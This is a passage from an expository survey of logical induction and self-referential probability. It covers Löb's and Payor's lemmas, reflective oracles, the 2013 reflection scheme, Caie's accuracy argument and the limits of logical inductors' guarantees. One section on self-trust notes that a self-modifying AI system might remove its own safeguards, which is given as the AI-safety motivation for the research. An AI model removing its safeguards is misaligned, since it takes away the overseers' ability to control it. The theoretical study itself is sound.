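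Löb's theorem still limits what a logical inductor believes about proofs. If Γ doesn't prove φ, it doesn't prove □φ → φ either, so the limiting price of □φ → φ is below $1. But for any computable f, Γ does prove "if φ_n has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then φ_n", because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. If one of them proves φ_n, then Γ proves φ_n. Otherwise, Γ proves that φ_n has no proof that short. The price of this sentence on day n therefore approaches $1. A logical inductor can become nearly certain that if the successor has a proof of at most f(n) symbols that button n is safe, then the button is safe.

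### From trusting beliefs to approving actions

A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions, so its trust covers only beliefs. Demski and colleagues use a different definition, in which one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times. The researchers' interest in this kind of trust comes from AI safety, where a system that can rewrite its own program might remove its safeguards.

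You can trust your later beliefs completely and still want to change your later actions. Demski and colleagues discuss a case in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $10. Your earlier self trusts your later belief that the coin landed heads, but would still like to prevent you from refusing to pay.

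Accurate beliefs can also support bad actions. In another of their cases, an agent chooses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it prefers red when q is below 1/3. An agent that expects to press red will press red twice and be right about itself, but it would have earned more if something had forced it to press green.

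### Cooperation and Payor's lemma

The agent in the button case has to cooperate with itself. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting a successor, but it can help with cooperation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Let x be "both players cooperate" in a game between two copies of FairBot. If Γ proves x, each copy finds its proof and cooperates, so Γ proves □x → x. By Löb's theorem, Γ proves x, and both copies cooperate.

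*Comparing Payor & Löb* objects that such cooperation is fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the players' theories can destroy it. Demski thinks a result by James Payor is a more promising basis for reasoners that use probabilities. Payor's lemma states:

If Γ proves □(□x → x) → x, then Γ proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Under this reading of the lemma, the group cooperates if verifying its own trustworthiness is enough to make it cooperate.

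The proof starts from the fact that x implies □x → x, so Γ proves □x → □(□x → x). By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x, so Γ proves □x → x. Γ also proves that this proof exists, which is □(□x → x), and therefore proves x. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't use a self-referential sentence like ψ or the fact that □A implies □□A.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* replaces □x with "x has probability above p", for a fixed p between 0 and 1. The proof still works if the theory proves that its theorems have probability 1 and that whenever it proves A → B, B is at least as probable as A. The proof never combines two uncertain beliefs. But Demski doesn't establish that a full set of probability axioms is consistent when the theory also describes the probabilities.

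*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) claims that an existing logic of probability meets the conditions. A commenter on the post objected that its argument equates probability 1 with provability, which is false in that logic. The post's author later called its framing somewhat confused.

The probabilistic proof doesn't carry over directly to logical inductors. Even if Γ proves A_n → B_n for every n, the price of B_n can be slightly below the price of A_n on any given day, so A_n might cost just over 90 cents and B_n just under. In 2025, Demski still didn't know how to turn the probabilistic lemma into a general procedure for making decisions.

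### When an agent has no reason to modify itself

Demski and colleagues take a more direct approach, using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in, so it pays the $10 after heads.

In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for all situations at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, not on what makes it behave that way, then for every plan that involves modifying itself, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without modification. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions at once never has to trust a decision it will make later.

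They also prove a result, under much stronger assumptions, for agents that choose one action at a time and know only the rule by which they will choose later. Each modification can change the response to only one situation, and the agent's choices in different situations must not conflict as they do in the button case. The agent must also expect its later choice to be as good as the best option it can now identify, without knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

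These results avoid Löb's obstacle because the agents use probabilities instead of proofs. But they assume that the agents can reason about their own expectations, which is where Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction. They identify two problems with using it for this purpose:

- Updateless decision theory relies on what an early self would have wanted, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything.
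- To plan for what it will later believe, the agent needs probabilities for complete descriptions of its later prices. A logical inductor gives meaningful prices to only finitely many sentences on any day, and a sentence listing all of those prices is longer than any of them.

Sam Eisenstat has proposed Bayesian Logical Induction, a modified version meant to deal with the missing probabilities. It adds rules for assigning probabilities to very long sentences, so that the reasoner's daily belief changes become ordinary conditioning on evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this version, together with further coherence conditions, would let them prove a more realistic result about agents that approve of their later actions.

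## Other accounts of probabilities that refer to themselves

A logical inductor is slightly wrong about its own probabilities on any given day, but becomes more accurate over time. In other accounts, the reasoner's probabilities are fixed, and the question is how much it can know about itself. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", written by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in 2013, three years before logical induction, describes a perfectly coherent reasoner that can consider any self-referential sentence. It knows each of its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly.

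### Certainty about open intervals

The language of a theory Γ can be extended with a symbol P, meant to stand for the reasoner's probabilities. A coherent reasoner spreads a total probability of 1 over the worlds consistent with Γ, and its probability for a sentence φ is the share that goes to worlds where φ is true. P also has a value for φ in each of these worlds, but coherence alone doesn't make that value match the reasoner's actual probability. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* gives the example of a coherent reasoner that assigns probability 1 to φ but probability 0 to the sentence "P(φ) = 1".

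We could try to rule this out by requiring, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent reasoner can meet this requirement. Let G be a sentence that Γ proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Under the requirement, P(G) is below 1 if and only if the reasoner is certain that P(G) < 1. A coherent reasoner is certain of that exactly when it is certain of G, so P(G) would be below 1 if and only if it equaled 1.

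The 2013 scheme keeps only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner who gives φ a probability of 0.3 is then certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.299999 and 0.300001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3. It also gives probability 0 to being wrong about P(φ) by any measurable amount. For example, it is certain that P(φ) is below 0.31, so it gives probability 0 to "P(φ) is between 0.4 and 0.5".

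For a sentence χ equivalent to "P(χ) < 0.8", the scheme leaves only one possible value:

- If P(χ) were below 0.8, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and so certain of χ. P(χ) would then be 1.
- If P(χ) were above 0.8, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and so certain that χ was false. P(χ) would then be 0.

So P(χ) is exactly 0.8, whereas a logical inductor's price only approaches the threshold. The intervals must be open (exclude their endpoints), because a closed interval from 0.8 to 0.8 would give the reasoner exact knowledge of P(χ) and bring back the contradiction. With open intervals, the reasoner is certain that P(χ) is within a billionth of 0.8, but the scheme doesn't specify the probability of "P(χ) < 0.8". That sentence is equivalent to χ, so the reasoner assigns it probability 0.8 as well, although it is false.

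A reasoner can be certain of every interval around 0.8 and still think the value is probably below 0.8, because some worlds consistent with Γ contain non-standard numbers. These are larger than every ordinary number, so dividing 1 by one of them gives a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary fraction. In the worlds where χ is true, the value of P for χ is below 0.8 by an infinitely small amount like this. *Walkthrough* quotes the paper's conclusion that Tarski's theorem depends, in a sense, on requiring "infinite precision", and that a reasoner who tolerates an infinitely small error can avoid the Liar paradox.

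### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof, like the proof for market prices, relies on a fixed point. For any coherent assignment of probabilities P′, consider the list of all statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that are true when P is read as P′. If P′(φ) is 0.3, the list contains "0.29 < P(φ) < 0.31" and infinitely many others. Let f(P′) be the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything on this list. A fixed point is an assignment P that belongs to f(P). It obeys the scheme because it gives probability 1 to every true interval statement about itself.

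The sentence χ shows what such a P must look like. If the guess for χ is below 0.8, every assignment in f(P′) gives χ probability 1, and if the guess is above 0.8, every assignment gives χ probability 0. If the guess is exactly 0.8, the list only places P(χ) in intervals around 0.8, so f(P′) includes assignments that give χ every probability from 0 to 1. The graph of f therefore stays at 1 up to 0.8, drops vertically to 0 and stays there. A guess can match its result only on the vertical drop, at 0.8. The abrupt trader in the market for χ_n produced the same jump from $1 to $0 but none of the values in between, so there was no stable price.

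Brouwer's theorem covers rules that return a single point. Kakutani's theorem extends it to rules that return a set of points, provided that each set is non-empty and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member). The rule must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of guesses approaches P′, and assignments chosen from their sets approach Q, then Q belongs to f(P′).

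Open intervals ensure that this condition holds. If P′(φ) is strictly between a and b, then guesses close enough to P′ also put φ strictly between a and b. The assignments chosen from their sets give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and therefore so does Q. This step fails with closed intervals. For example, the guesses for φ could be 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, which all lie outside the closed interval from 0 to 0.5, although their limit, 0.5, lies inside it. Q then need not give probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is at most 0.5.

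Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to calculate the fixed point, and no program can compute one exactly, because no computable assignment of probabilities is fully coherent over Γ. But the post *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents a later result, by Sam Eisenstat and a co-author, that some assignments that obey the scheme are limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its estimate of each probability so that the estimates converge to the right value, although nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is.

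The limiting prices of a logical inductor are limit-computable too, but they don't have to obey the scheme. The inductor that would set all its prices to 0 if its deductive process became inconsistent is a counterexample. Its limiting price for 1 + 1 = 2 is $1, but it never becomes certain that this limit is above 50 cents.

### Certain of something false

Under the scheme, the reasoner has a false belief about the probability it assigns to the sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and hence certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1. But this means the reasoner is certain of G, and so is certain that P(G) is below 1.

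The reasoner is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and above every other ordinary fraction less than 1. In a world that contains only ordinary numbers, no number can be both below 1 and above all these fractions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that every coherent reasoner who obeys the scheme gives probability 0 to the worlds that contain only ordinary numbers, which are the worlds most people think arithmetic describes.

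The proof depends on countable additivity, a law of probability which implies that anyone certain of each statement on an infinite list is certain of all of them together. The same post constructs probabilities that obey the law only for finite lists, are confined to worlds with ordinary numbers, and satisfy a version of the scheme.

The problem also appears in the probabilities of individual sentences. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is less than 1 − 1/n for some n, because this follows from P(G) being below 1. But for each n, it is certain that P(G) is not less than 1 − 1/n. Campbell-Moore points out in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) that the construction badly fails the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number has property B" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property B". Here the first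 probability is 1, and the others are all 0.

Making the probabilities limit-computable can't fix this. A limit-computable assignment is definable in arithmetic, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that no assignment definable in arithmetic both satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives every arithmetical truth probability 1.

A logical inductor does better with the corresponding sentence κ_n, "my price for this sentence on day n is not exactly $1". On late days it is nearly certain of κ_n, and κ_n is true. This requires no infinitely small quantities, because the price is an ordinary fraction computed by a program.

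The 2013 reasoner also can't believe that it obeys the scheme. Let S be the statement that its probabilities are coherent and obey the scheme for every sentence. If we assume S, the reasoning we just used about G shows that P(G) = 1. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", S implies that G is false. But the reasoner is certain of G, so it must give S probability 0. It is then certain that its probabilities are incoherent or violate the scheme for some sentence, even though it is right about each of them to within any margin. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind.

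### Oracles that answer at random

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs that have each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither run ever finishes.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, let such programs consult an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that answers questions no program may be able to answer. An oracle that knows which ordinary programs halt would not help the players, because it can't predict programs that consult the oracle themselves. A reflective oracle can. Its questions have the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M always outputs 0 or 1, may toss coins, and may put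 questions to the same oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Suppose a program C queries an oracle about whether C will output 1 with probability greater than 0.8. C outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

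If 1 − q were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer yes, and C would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer no, and C would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q is exactly 0.8. The oracle answers yes with probability 0.2, and C outputs 1 with probability 0.8. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a version with a threshold of 1/2, where both answers are equally likely.

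C can still find its own probability to any precision. If it asks about 0.79, the oracle always answers yes, and if it asks about 0.81, the oracle always answers no. Only the question about 0.8 itself gets a random answer. If a program instead does whatever the oracle predicts, with a threshold of 1/2, it can consistently output 1 always, never, or half the time. These three solutions match the three prices that a logical inductor can give to the sentence θ_n, which is true if and only if its price is above 50 cents.

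The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. A guess now assigns every question a probability of being answered yes and every program a probability of outputting 1. When the two probabilities being compared are equal, the answer may be yes with any probability, which fills the gap in the graph just as the open intervals do in the 2013 scheme.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more concrete proof for a finite set of questions about programs that ask only those questions, a limited number of times. They turn the questions into players in a game, so that any Nash equilibrium of the game supplies the oracle's answers. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, possibly random, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Any method for finding such equilibria can therefore find the answers.

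The connection also runs the other way. An agent can choose between actions 0 and 1 with a single question. Let u(0) and u(1) be the value of each action's outcome to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let E be a program that simulates both outcomes and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 0 is worth 0.6, this probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, the oracle answers yes, and the agent chooses action 1. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may choose its answer at random. E's simulation may include other agents who consult the oracle about this agent, but the simulation doesn't run forever, because each agent asks one question and then acts.

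Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that use a reflective oracle to maximize expected utility always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some such oracle. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

Reflective oracles have since led to results about players who must learn what their opponents will do. A player who learns by updating probabilities must initially give positive probability to the strategies her opponents actually use, a condition known as a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because the opponents are also learning about her, so the strategies she considers must include ones as sophisticated as her own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends a 2016 conference paper and uses reflective oracles to construct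 a class of limit-computable strategies that meets the condition in every computable game. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know which game they are playing.

### Exactness and computability

The two constructions and logical induction give the same number for a self-undermining sentence or program, but they differ in what that number means and in how a reasoner could obtain it.

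| | 2013 reflection scheme | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program compute it? | At best in the limit | At best in the limit | Yes, every day's prices |
| How well does it know its own values? | To within any fraction | To within any fraction | To within a shrinking margin, after an unknown delay |
| What happens at a threshold of 0.8? | The probability is exactly 0.8, and the reasoner is 80% sure it is lower | The program outputs 1 with a chance of exactly 0.8 | The price is close to 0.8, on a side that efficient traders can't predict |

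For the program C, 0.8 is a real chance, because C behaves differently on different runs. A logical inductor's sentence χ_n is either true or false, and its price of about 80 cents reflects what efficient traders can't yet work out. In the 2013 scheme, the sentence "P(χ) < 0.8" is false of the reasoner's actual probabilities, and the reasoner could never discover this by thinking longer.

The number is exact only in the two constructions that no program can carry out. A program that had to print exactly 0.8 for χ could check that it had done so, which would show that χ was false. Logical induction avoids this because the program finishes each day's prices before anyone has proved what they are. A reflective oracle answers only questions about the outputs of programs, so unlike the other two accounts, it doesn't provide a probability for the twin prime conjecture.

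### Probability ranges and axioms

Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in rounds. It settles "1 + 1 = 2" first, then "'1 + 1 = 2' is true", and so on, but it never settles the Liar. Campbell-Moore applies the same procedure to a set of possible worlds with probabilities attached, and some sentences end up with only a range of probabilities, such as "between 0 and 1". She restates the principle of self-knowledge using a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that φ has a probability of at least r, the reasoner is certain that it does. The procedure never settles which side of the threshold χ's probability is on, so the principle doesn't apply to χ and no contradiction follows. If the probabilities attached to the worlds are countably additive, the result also satisfies a suitable version of the Gaifman condition. However, a range doesn't help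 a reasoner decide whether to pay 60 cents for a bet on χ. Christiano and his co-authors had a related worry about theories that leave sentences undefined. In the excerpt that MIRI published, they complain that nothing limits how many sentences remain undefined, and that many properties of practical interest are left undefined too.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* examines which laws a self-referential notion of probability should obey, without constructing particular probabilities. Its recommended system has the usual laws for finite combinations of sentences, plus a rule that whatever the system proves has probability 1. This system is consistent, and its theorems can all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, but it allows very little self-knowledge. One can add the axiom that a reasoner who is certain that she is certain of φ is certain of φ, but not the axiom that a reasoner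 who is less than certain of φ is certain that she is less than certain of it. Even turning the rule into an axiom, "everything this system proves has probability 1", leads to a contradiction, because the reasoner would then be certain of the axiom and could use it to prove the system's own consistency. The 2013 scheme avoids this difficulty because it describes the reasoner from outside and doesn't require the reasoner to believe it. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* also considers a stronger system that includes the Gaifman condition. For some property, that system proves separately for each ordinary number that the number has the property, but also proves that some number lacks it. The paper calls this defect almost as bad as inconsistency and recommends the weaker system.

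### Caie's argument for incoherence

All these accounts are meant to keep as much of ordinary probability theory as possible. Michael Caie argued in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) that sentences like χ can make it rational to violate the laws of probability. One of his arguments is that obeying those laws conflicts with self-knowledge in such cases. Another is based on accuracy, which philosophers more often use to defend coherence.

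The usual accuracy argument measures how far a person's degrees of belief, or credences, are from the truth. Suppose someone gives credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Whether or not it rains, her total squared error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she gave each 0.5, her total would be 0.5 either way. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate however the facts turn out, so incoherence seems irrational.

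Let ψ be a sentence that is true if and only if your credence in ψ is below 0.5. Let x be your credence in ψ and y your credence in its negation.

- If x is below 0.5, ψ is true, and the total squared error is (1 − x)² + y². For a coherent person, y is 1 − x, so the error is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5.
- If x is 0.5 or more, ψ is false, and the error is x² + (1 − y)². For a coherent person, this is 2x², which is at least 0.5.

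The best coherent credences are therefore 0.5 in both ψ and its negation, with an error of 0.5. But credences of 0.5 in ψ and 1 in its negation have an error of only 0.5² + 0 = 0.25, the lowest of any pair. These credences add up to 1.5. They also meet the demand for self-knowledge, since the person is correctly certain that her credence in ψ is not below 0.5.

By the usual argument, a person should replace this pair with credences of 0.25 in ψ and 0.75 in its negation, because her error would fall whether ψ is false (from 0.25 to 0.125) or true (from 1.25 to 1.125). But adopting a credence of 0.25 in ψ makes ψ true, so her error rises from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie compares the errors a person would have if she adopted each pair, whereas the usual argument holds the truth of ψ fixed.

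Campbell-Moore shows that people can produce sentences like ψ by accident in ordinary speech. In her example, a candidate named Smith remarks during an election campaign that he gives little credence to whatever the next Prime Minister says that day. Smith himself will be the next Prime Minister, though he doesn't know it, so his remark is partly about his own credence in that remark. She also notes in the abstract of her 2016 thesis that such sentences are closely connected to cases like Alice's promotion, where someone's confidence affects the outcome.

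### Scoring beliefs that change the facts

Campbell-Moore replied to Caie in 2015. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argues that the failure of self-knowledge doesn't come from the laws of probability, and that Caie's way of comparing accuracy has three defects: it conflicts with Dutch book considerations, it depends on how one measures error, and it also leads to failures of self-knowledge.

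A small change to ψ illustrates the last of these. Let ψ′ be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is not above 0.5". A credence of exactly 0.5 makes this sentence true. By the same calculation as before, the most accurate credences are 0.5 in ψ′ and 0 in its negation, again with an error of 0.25. But if the person knew that her credence in ψ′ was not above 0.5, she would be certain of ψ′, because the two claims are the same. For this sentence, Caie's standard therefore recommends credences that are incoherent and still lack the self-knowledge that giving up the laws of probability was supposed to allow.

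The measure of error matters because Caie's comparison can involve trading one error for others. Suppose one set of credences gives a person a single error of 0.6, and another gives her two errors of 0.4. The second set is better by squared error, with a total of 0.32 against 0.36. The first is better by the logarithmic score, another standard measure, with a total of about 0.92 against 1.02. In the usual accuracy argument, the choice between these two measures makes no difference, because by either one every incoherent set of credences is worse than some coherent set whatever the facts are.

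Someone with credences of 0.5 in ψ and 1 in its negation would lose money by betting, because she would pay $1.50 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. Coherent credences don't protect her either if the bookie knows them. Credences of 0.5 in both make ψ false, so the bookie can sell her a bet on ψ for 50 cents and keep the money. Whatever her credence in ψ, the bookie can work out from it whether ψ is true. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore suggests that in such a case agents should not bet according to their credences.

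Other philosophers have questioned whether a credence deserves any credit for making itself accurate. In 2013, Hilary Greaves described a case in which a woman called Emily can see a child playing in a garden. Several more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. The more confident Emily is that she sees a child, the less likely they are to come out. If she is certain, each comes out with probability 1/2, and if her credence is 0, they all come out.

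Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes her eyes, her best option is a credence of 0.5 for each of the ten, which gives a total squared error of 10 · 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, she is wrong about that but can be certain and right about the other ten, so her total error is 1. If beliefs are judged by their consequences, she should therefore deny what she plainly sees.

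Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein responded in 2019 that such cases confuse a state of belief with the act of adopting it. A belief is meant to fit the world, not to change the world to fit it, so they would judge Emily's credences against the facts as they stand and give her no credit for drawing children out of a summerhouse. On this view, Caie is right that adopting credences of 0.5 and 1 would reduce a person's error, but that is a reason to want those credences, not evidence that they are justified. Someone who thinks that only accuracy matters in a belief may not accept the distinction.

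### Where logical induction stands

A logical inductor doesn't adopt Caie's credences. Let χ_n be true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents. If χ_n cost 50 cents and its negation cost $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.50 on those days. It would owe exactly $1 per pair, because exactly one of the two sentences is true, and it could wait for the deductive process to confirm this. Both prices instead approach 50 cents, so their total squared error approaches 0.5, twice that of Caie's pair.

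The inductor also couldn't keep χ_n false by pricing it at 50 cents every day, because it would learn that χ_n was always false and the price would fall.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable reasoner can come as close as we like to coherence and can know its own prices to within a shrinking margin. The only self-knowledge it permanently lacks concerns prices almost exactly at a threshold. This answers part of Caie's case for giving up coherence, which relied on the conflict between coherence and self-knowledge.

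The argument from accuracy is harder to answer this way, because the logical induction criterion measures profits rather than errors. The program that sets the prices calculates what a trader would gain if χ_n were true and if it were false, but does not account for the effect of the price on whether χ_n is true. In this respect it holds the facts fixed, as Konek and Levinstein recommend, though the algorithm's working this way does not show that they are right.

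The criterion also assumes that the reasoner trades at her own prices, which Campbell-Moore advises against for sentences like ψ. A bettor who could see the exact price of χ_n and switch abruptly from buying to selling would win every day. A logical inductor is safe from this bettor only because the criterion excludes discontinuous traders. Someone who agrees with Campbell-Moore could accept the criterion for the digits of π and still ask why it should determine anyone's credence in χ_n.

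## What the guarantees do not promise

The theorems about a logical inductor's self-knowledge say that certain errors approach 0. That is compatible with any behaviour at all on the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result about this, which they call closure under finite perturbations:

If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

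To see why, suppose the markets differ only on the first million days and an efficient trader exploits one of them. The trader's later orders may depend on the early prices, which differ in the other market. But only finitely many of the exploited market's early prices are above 0, so we can write them into the trader's program as fixed numbers. From day 1,000,001 on, the rewritten trader places the same orders in the other market, at the same prices. The early days change its total by a bounded amount, so its possible gains are still unlimited and its possible losses are still bounded.

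A logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that suddenly becomes certain, wrongly, that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. A reasoner who learns only by conditioning on evidence could never recover from this, because conditioning can't move a probability away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor always recovers eventually, but the logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long that takes.

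### A million days of zeros

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change all its prices on the first million days to 0. On those days, the reasoner gives no credence to "1 + 1 = 2" or to its negation, and a trader could collect a free share of "1 + 1 = 2" each day and end up about a million dollars ahead.

This reasoner satisfies the introspection theorem from the first day. The theorem is about self-reports such as "my price for φ_n is between 60 and 80 cents". While all prices are 0, every such report is false, because the lower bound can't be negative and so a price of 0 can't be above it. The reasoner correctly gives each report a price of 0. The published proof's formula for the error comes to 1/n, which is 0.001 on day 1,000.

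The problem appears in self-reports that state only an upper bound, such as "My price for φ_n is below 50 cents." This self-report is true on each of the million days, but its price is 0. The same formula now gives an error of 1 + 1/n, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the self-report's price on those days.

Expectations behave similarly. The reasoner's estimate of any quantity is an average of prices, so it is 0. This estimate is correct for the reasoner's price for φ_n but wrong for one minus that price, which is 1.

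The self-trust formulas also hold. One of them compares today's price with today's estimate of a later price, and both are 0. So on day 1,000,000, the reasoner expects the price of "1 + 1 = 2" to be $0 the next day, but if the original inductor has learned this sentence by then, the price will jump to nearly $1.

So a reasoner can satisfy these formulas on a given day and still be badly wrong about itself. The formulas are informative only on late days, when the other theorems also make its prices nearly coherent. The early prices of zero don't affect any limit. For example, the price of the paradoxical sentence χ_n still approaches 80 cents, although for the first million days χ_n is true and its price is zero.

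We could have chosen a billion days instead. For any day we name, some logical inductor misjudges its own prices on that day.

### Self-reports that are wrong every day

Even without such tampering, a logical inductor has false beliefs about itself every day. It gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences on any day. Some sentence φ therefore has price 0, and so does the true self-report "my price for φ today is below 50 cents".

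Let φ_n be the first such sentence on day n, ordered by length and then alphabetically. The self-reports about these sentences are all theorems, yet the reasoner assigns them probability 0 every day. This doesn't contradict the introspection theorem, which applies only to sequences that an efficient program can list. No efficient program can list these sentences, because finding φ_n requires computing the reasoner's probabilities for day n.

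The digits of π provide another example. Suppose each sentence in a list correctly states a digit of π, with later sentences covering later digits. Every sentence is a theorem, but if no efficient method can predict the digits, a logical inductor gives the nth sentence a probability of only about 10% on day n. Provability induction doesn't apply, because writing the list requires knowing the digits.

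The theorems guarantee nothing about a single sentence on a single day. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, φ and ψ. On day 17 it prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second gives φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ. Their definition therefore caps conditional prices at 1.

### How long the reasoner takes

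The published algorithm's running time isn't fully defined, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. For logical inductors in general, Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave its exact form as an open problem.

A "day" in logical induction is a step in the computation and can take any amount of time, so a market can settle in fewer days by using more computation each day. Suppose a new market posts on day n the prices that an existing logical inductor would post on day 2^n. If the deductive process is sped up in the same way, the new market is also a logical inductor. A price that took 1,024 days to settle now takes 10. But to compute the prices for day 10, the program has to run the old market for 1,024 days, so the change saves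 no computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can predict when a logical inductor will become confident of a theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin and compute a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1. We could then write a program that decides whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. It would search for a proof of φ while running the market, and check whether φ's price ever falls outside a margin after the day computed for that margin.

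- If φ is a theorem, we eventually find a proof.
- If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1. For a small enough margin, the price will be too low on some day after the one the program named.

Either way we get an answer. But no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem of a theory like Peano arithmetic, so the predicting program can't exist.

To compute the error ε_n in the introspection theorem, we have to run the market up to day n, because the formula uses that day's prices for φ_n and its self-report. Garrabrant and colleagues don't say whether a program could predict when these errors become small, but the sentences that the reasoner misjudges every day show that no program can do so for every efficiently computable sequence.

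No program can read the code of every such sequence and name a day after which the errors stay below 0.1. If one could, we could write a sequence that runs the program on its own code, waits until the named day has passed, and then includes one sentence whose self-report is true but to which the reasoner assigns probability zero. The reasoner would then be completely wrong after the named day. Finding that sentence takes a long time, but it happens only once, so the sequence is still efficiently computable. A program might still be able to name such a day for one particular sequence.

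### A bound on the number of mistakes

The published algorithm does satisfy one explicit bound at every finite time, which follows from the numbers in its proof although Garrabrant and colleagues don't state it. The trading firm can never be more than $1 ahead, and it can lose at most $2 on everything except the kth trader's version with a budget of b dollars, which has weight 2^(−k−b). That version can therefore never be more than

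3 · 2^(k+b) dollars

ahead in any world that is possible at the time.

For example, suppose the tenth trader on the list looks for underpriced self-reports, always risks less than $1, and gains at least 10 cents from each one. A budget of $1 never restricts this trader, so it can gain at most 3 · 2^11 = $6,144 and profit from at most 61,440 mistakes. If the same trader were 100th on the list, the bound would be about 7.6 · 10^31 mistakes, which is too large to be useful in practice.

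We also can't tell from the bound when the mistakes will occur. The reasoner can repeat the same mistake while a trader waits for the deductive process to settle its bets. The bound applies only to this algorithm. In the market with a million days of zeros, for example, a trader in tenth place could gain about a million dollars.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory for not usefully estimating how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks, and for giving no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can do. The theorems describe what every logical inductor eventually learns, but they do not establish what is impossible for all of them.

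### From the algorithm to working programs

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend logical inductors for practical use. The search for prices alone can take too long. Suppose the traders bet on only ten sentences and the program tries every combination of prices in whole cents. It has to check each of the 101^10, or about 10^20, combinations against 1,024 assignments of truth values. At a billion combinations a second, a full search would take about 3,500 years. Some days also require finer prices than whole cents.

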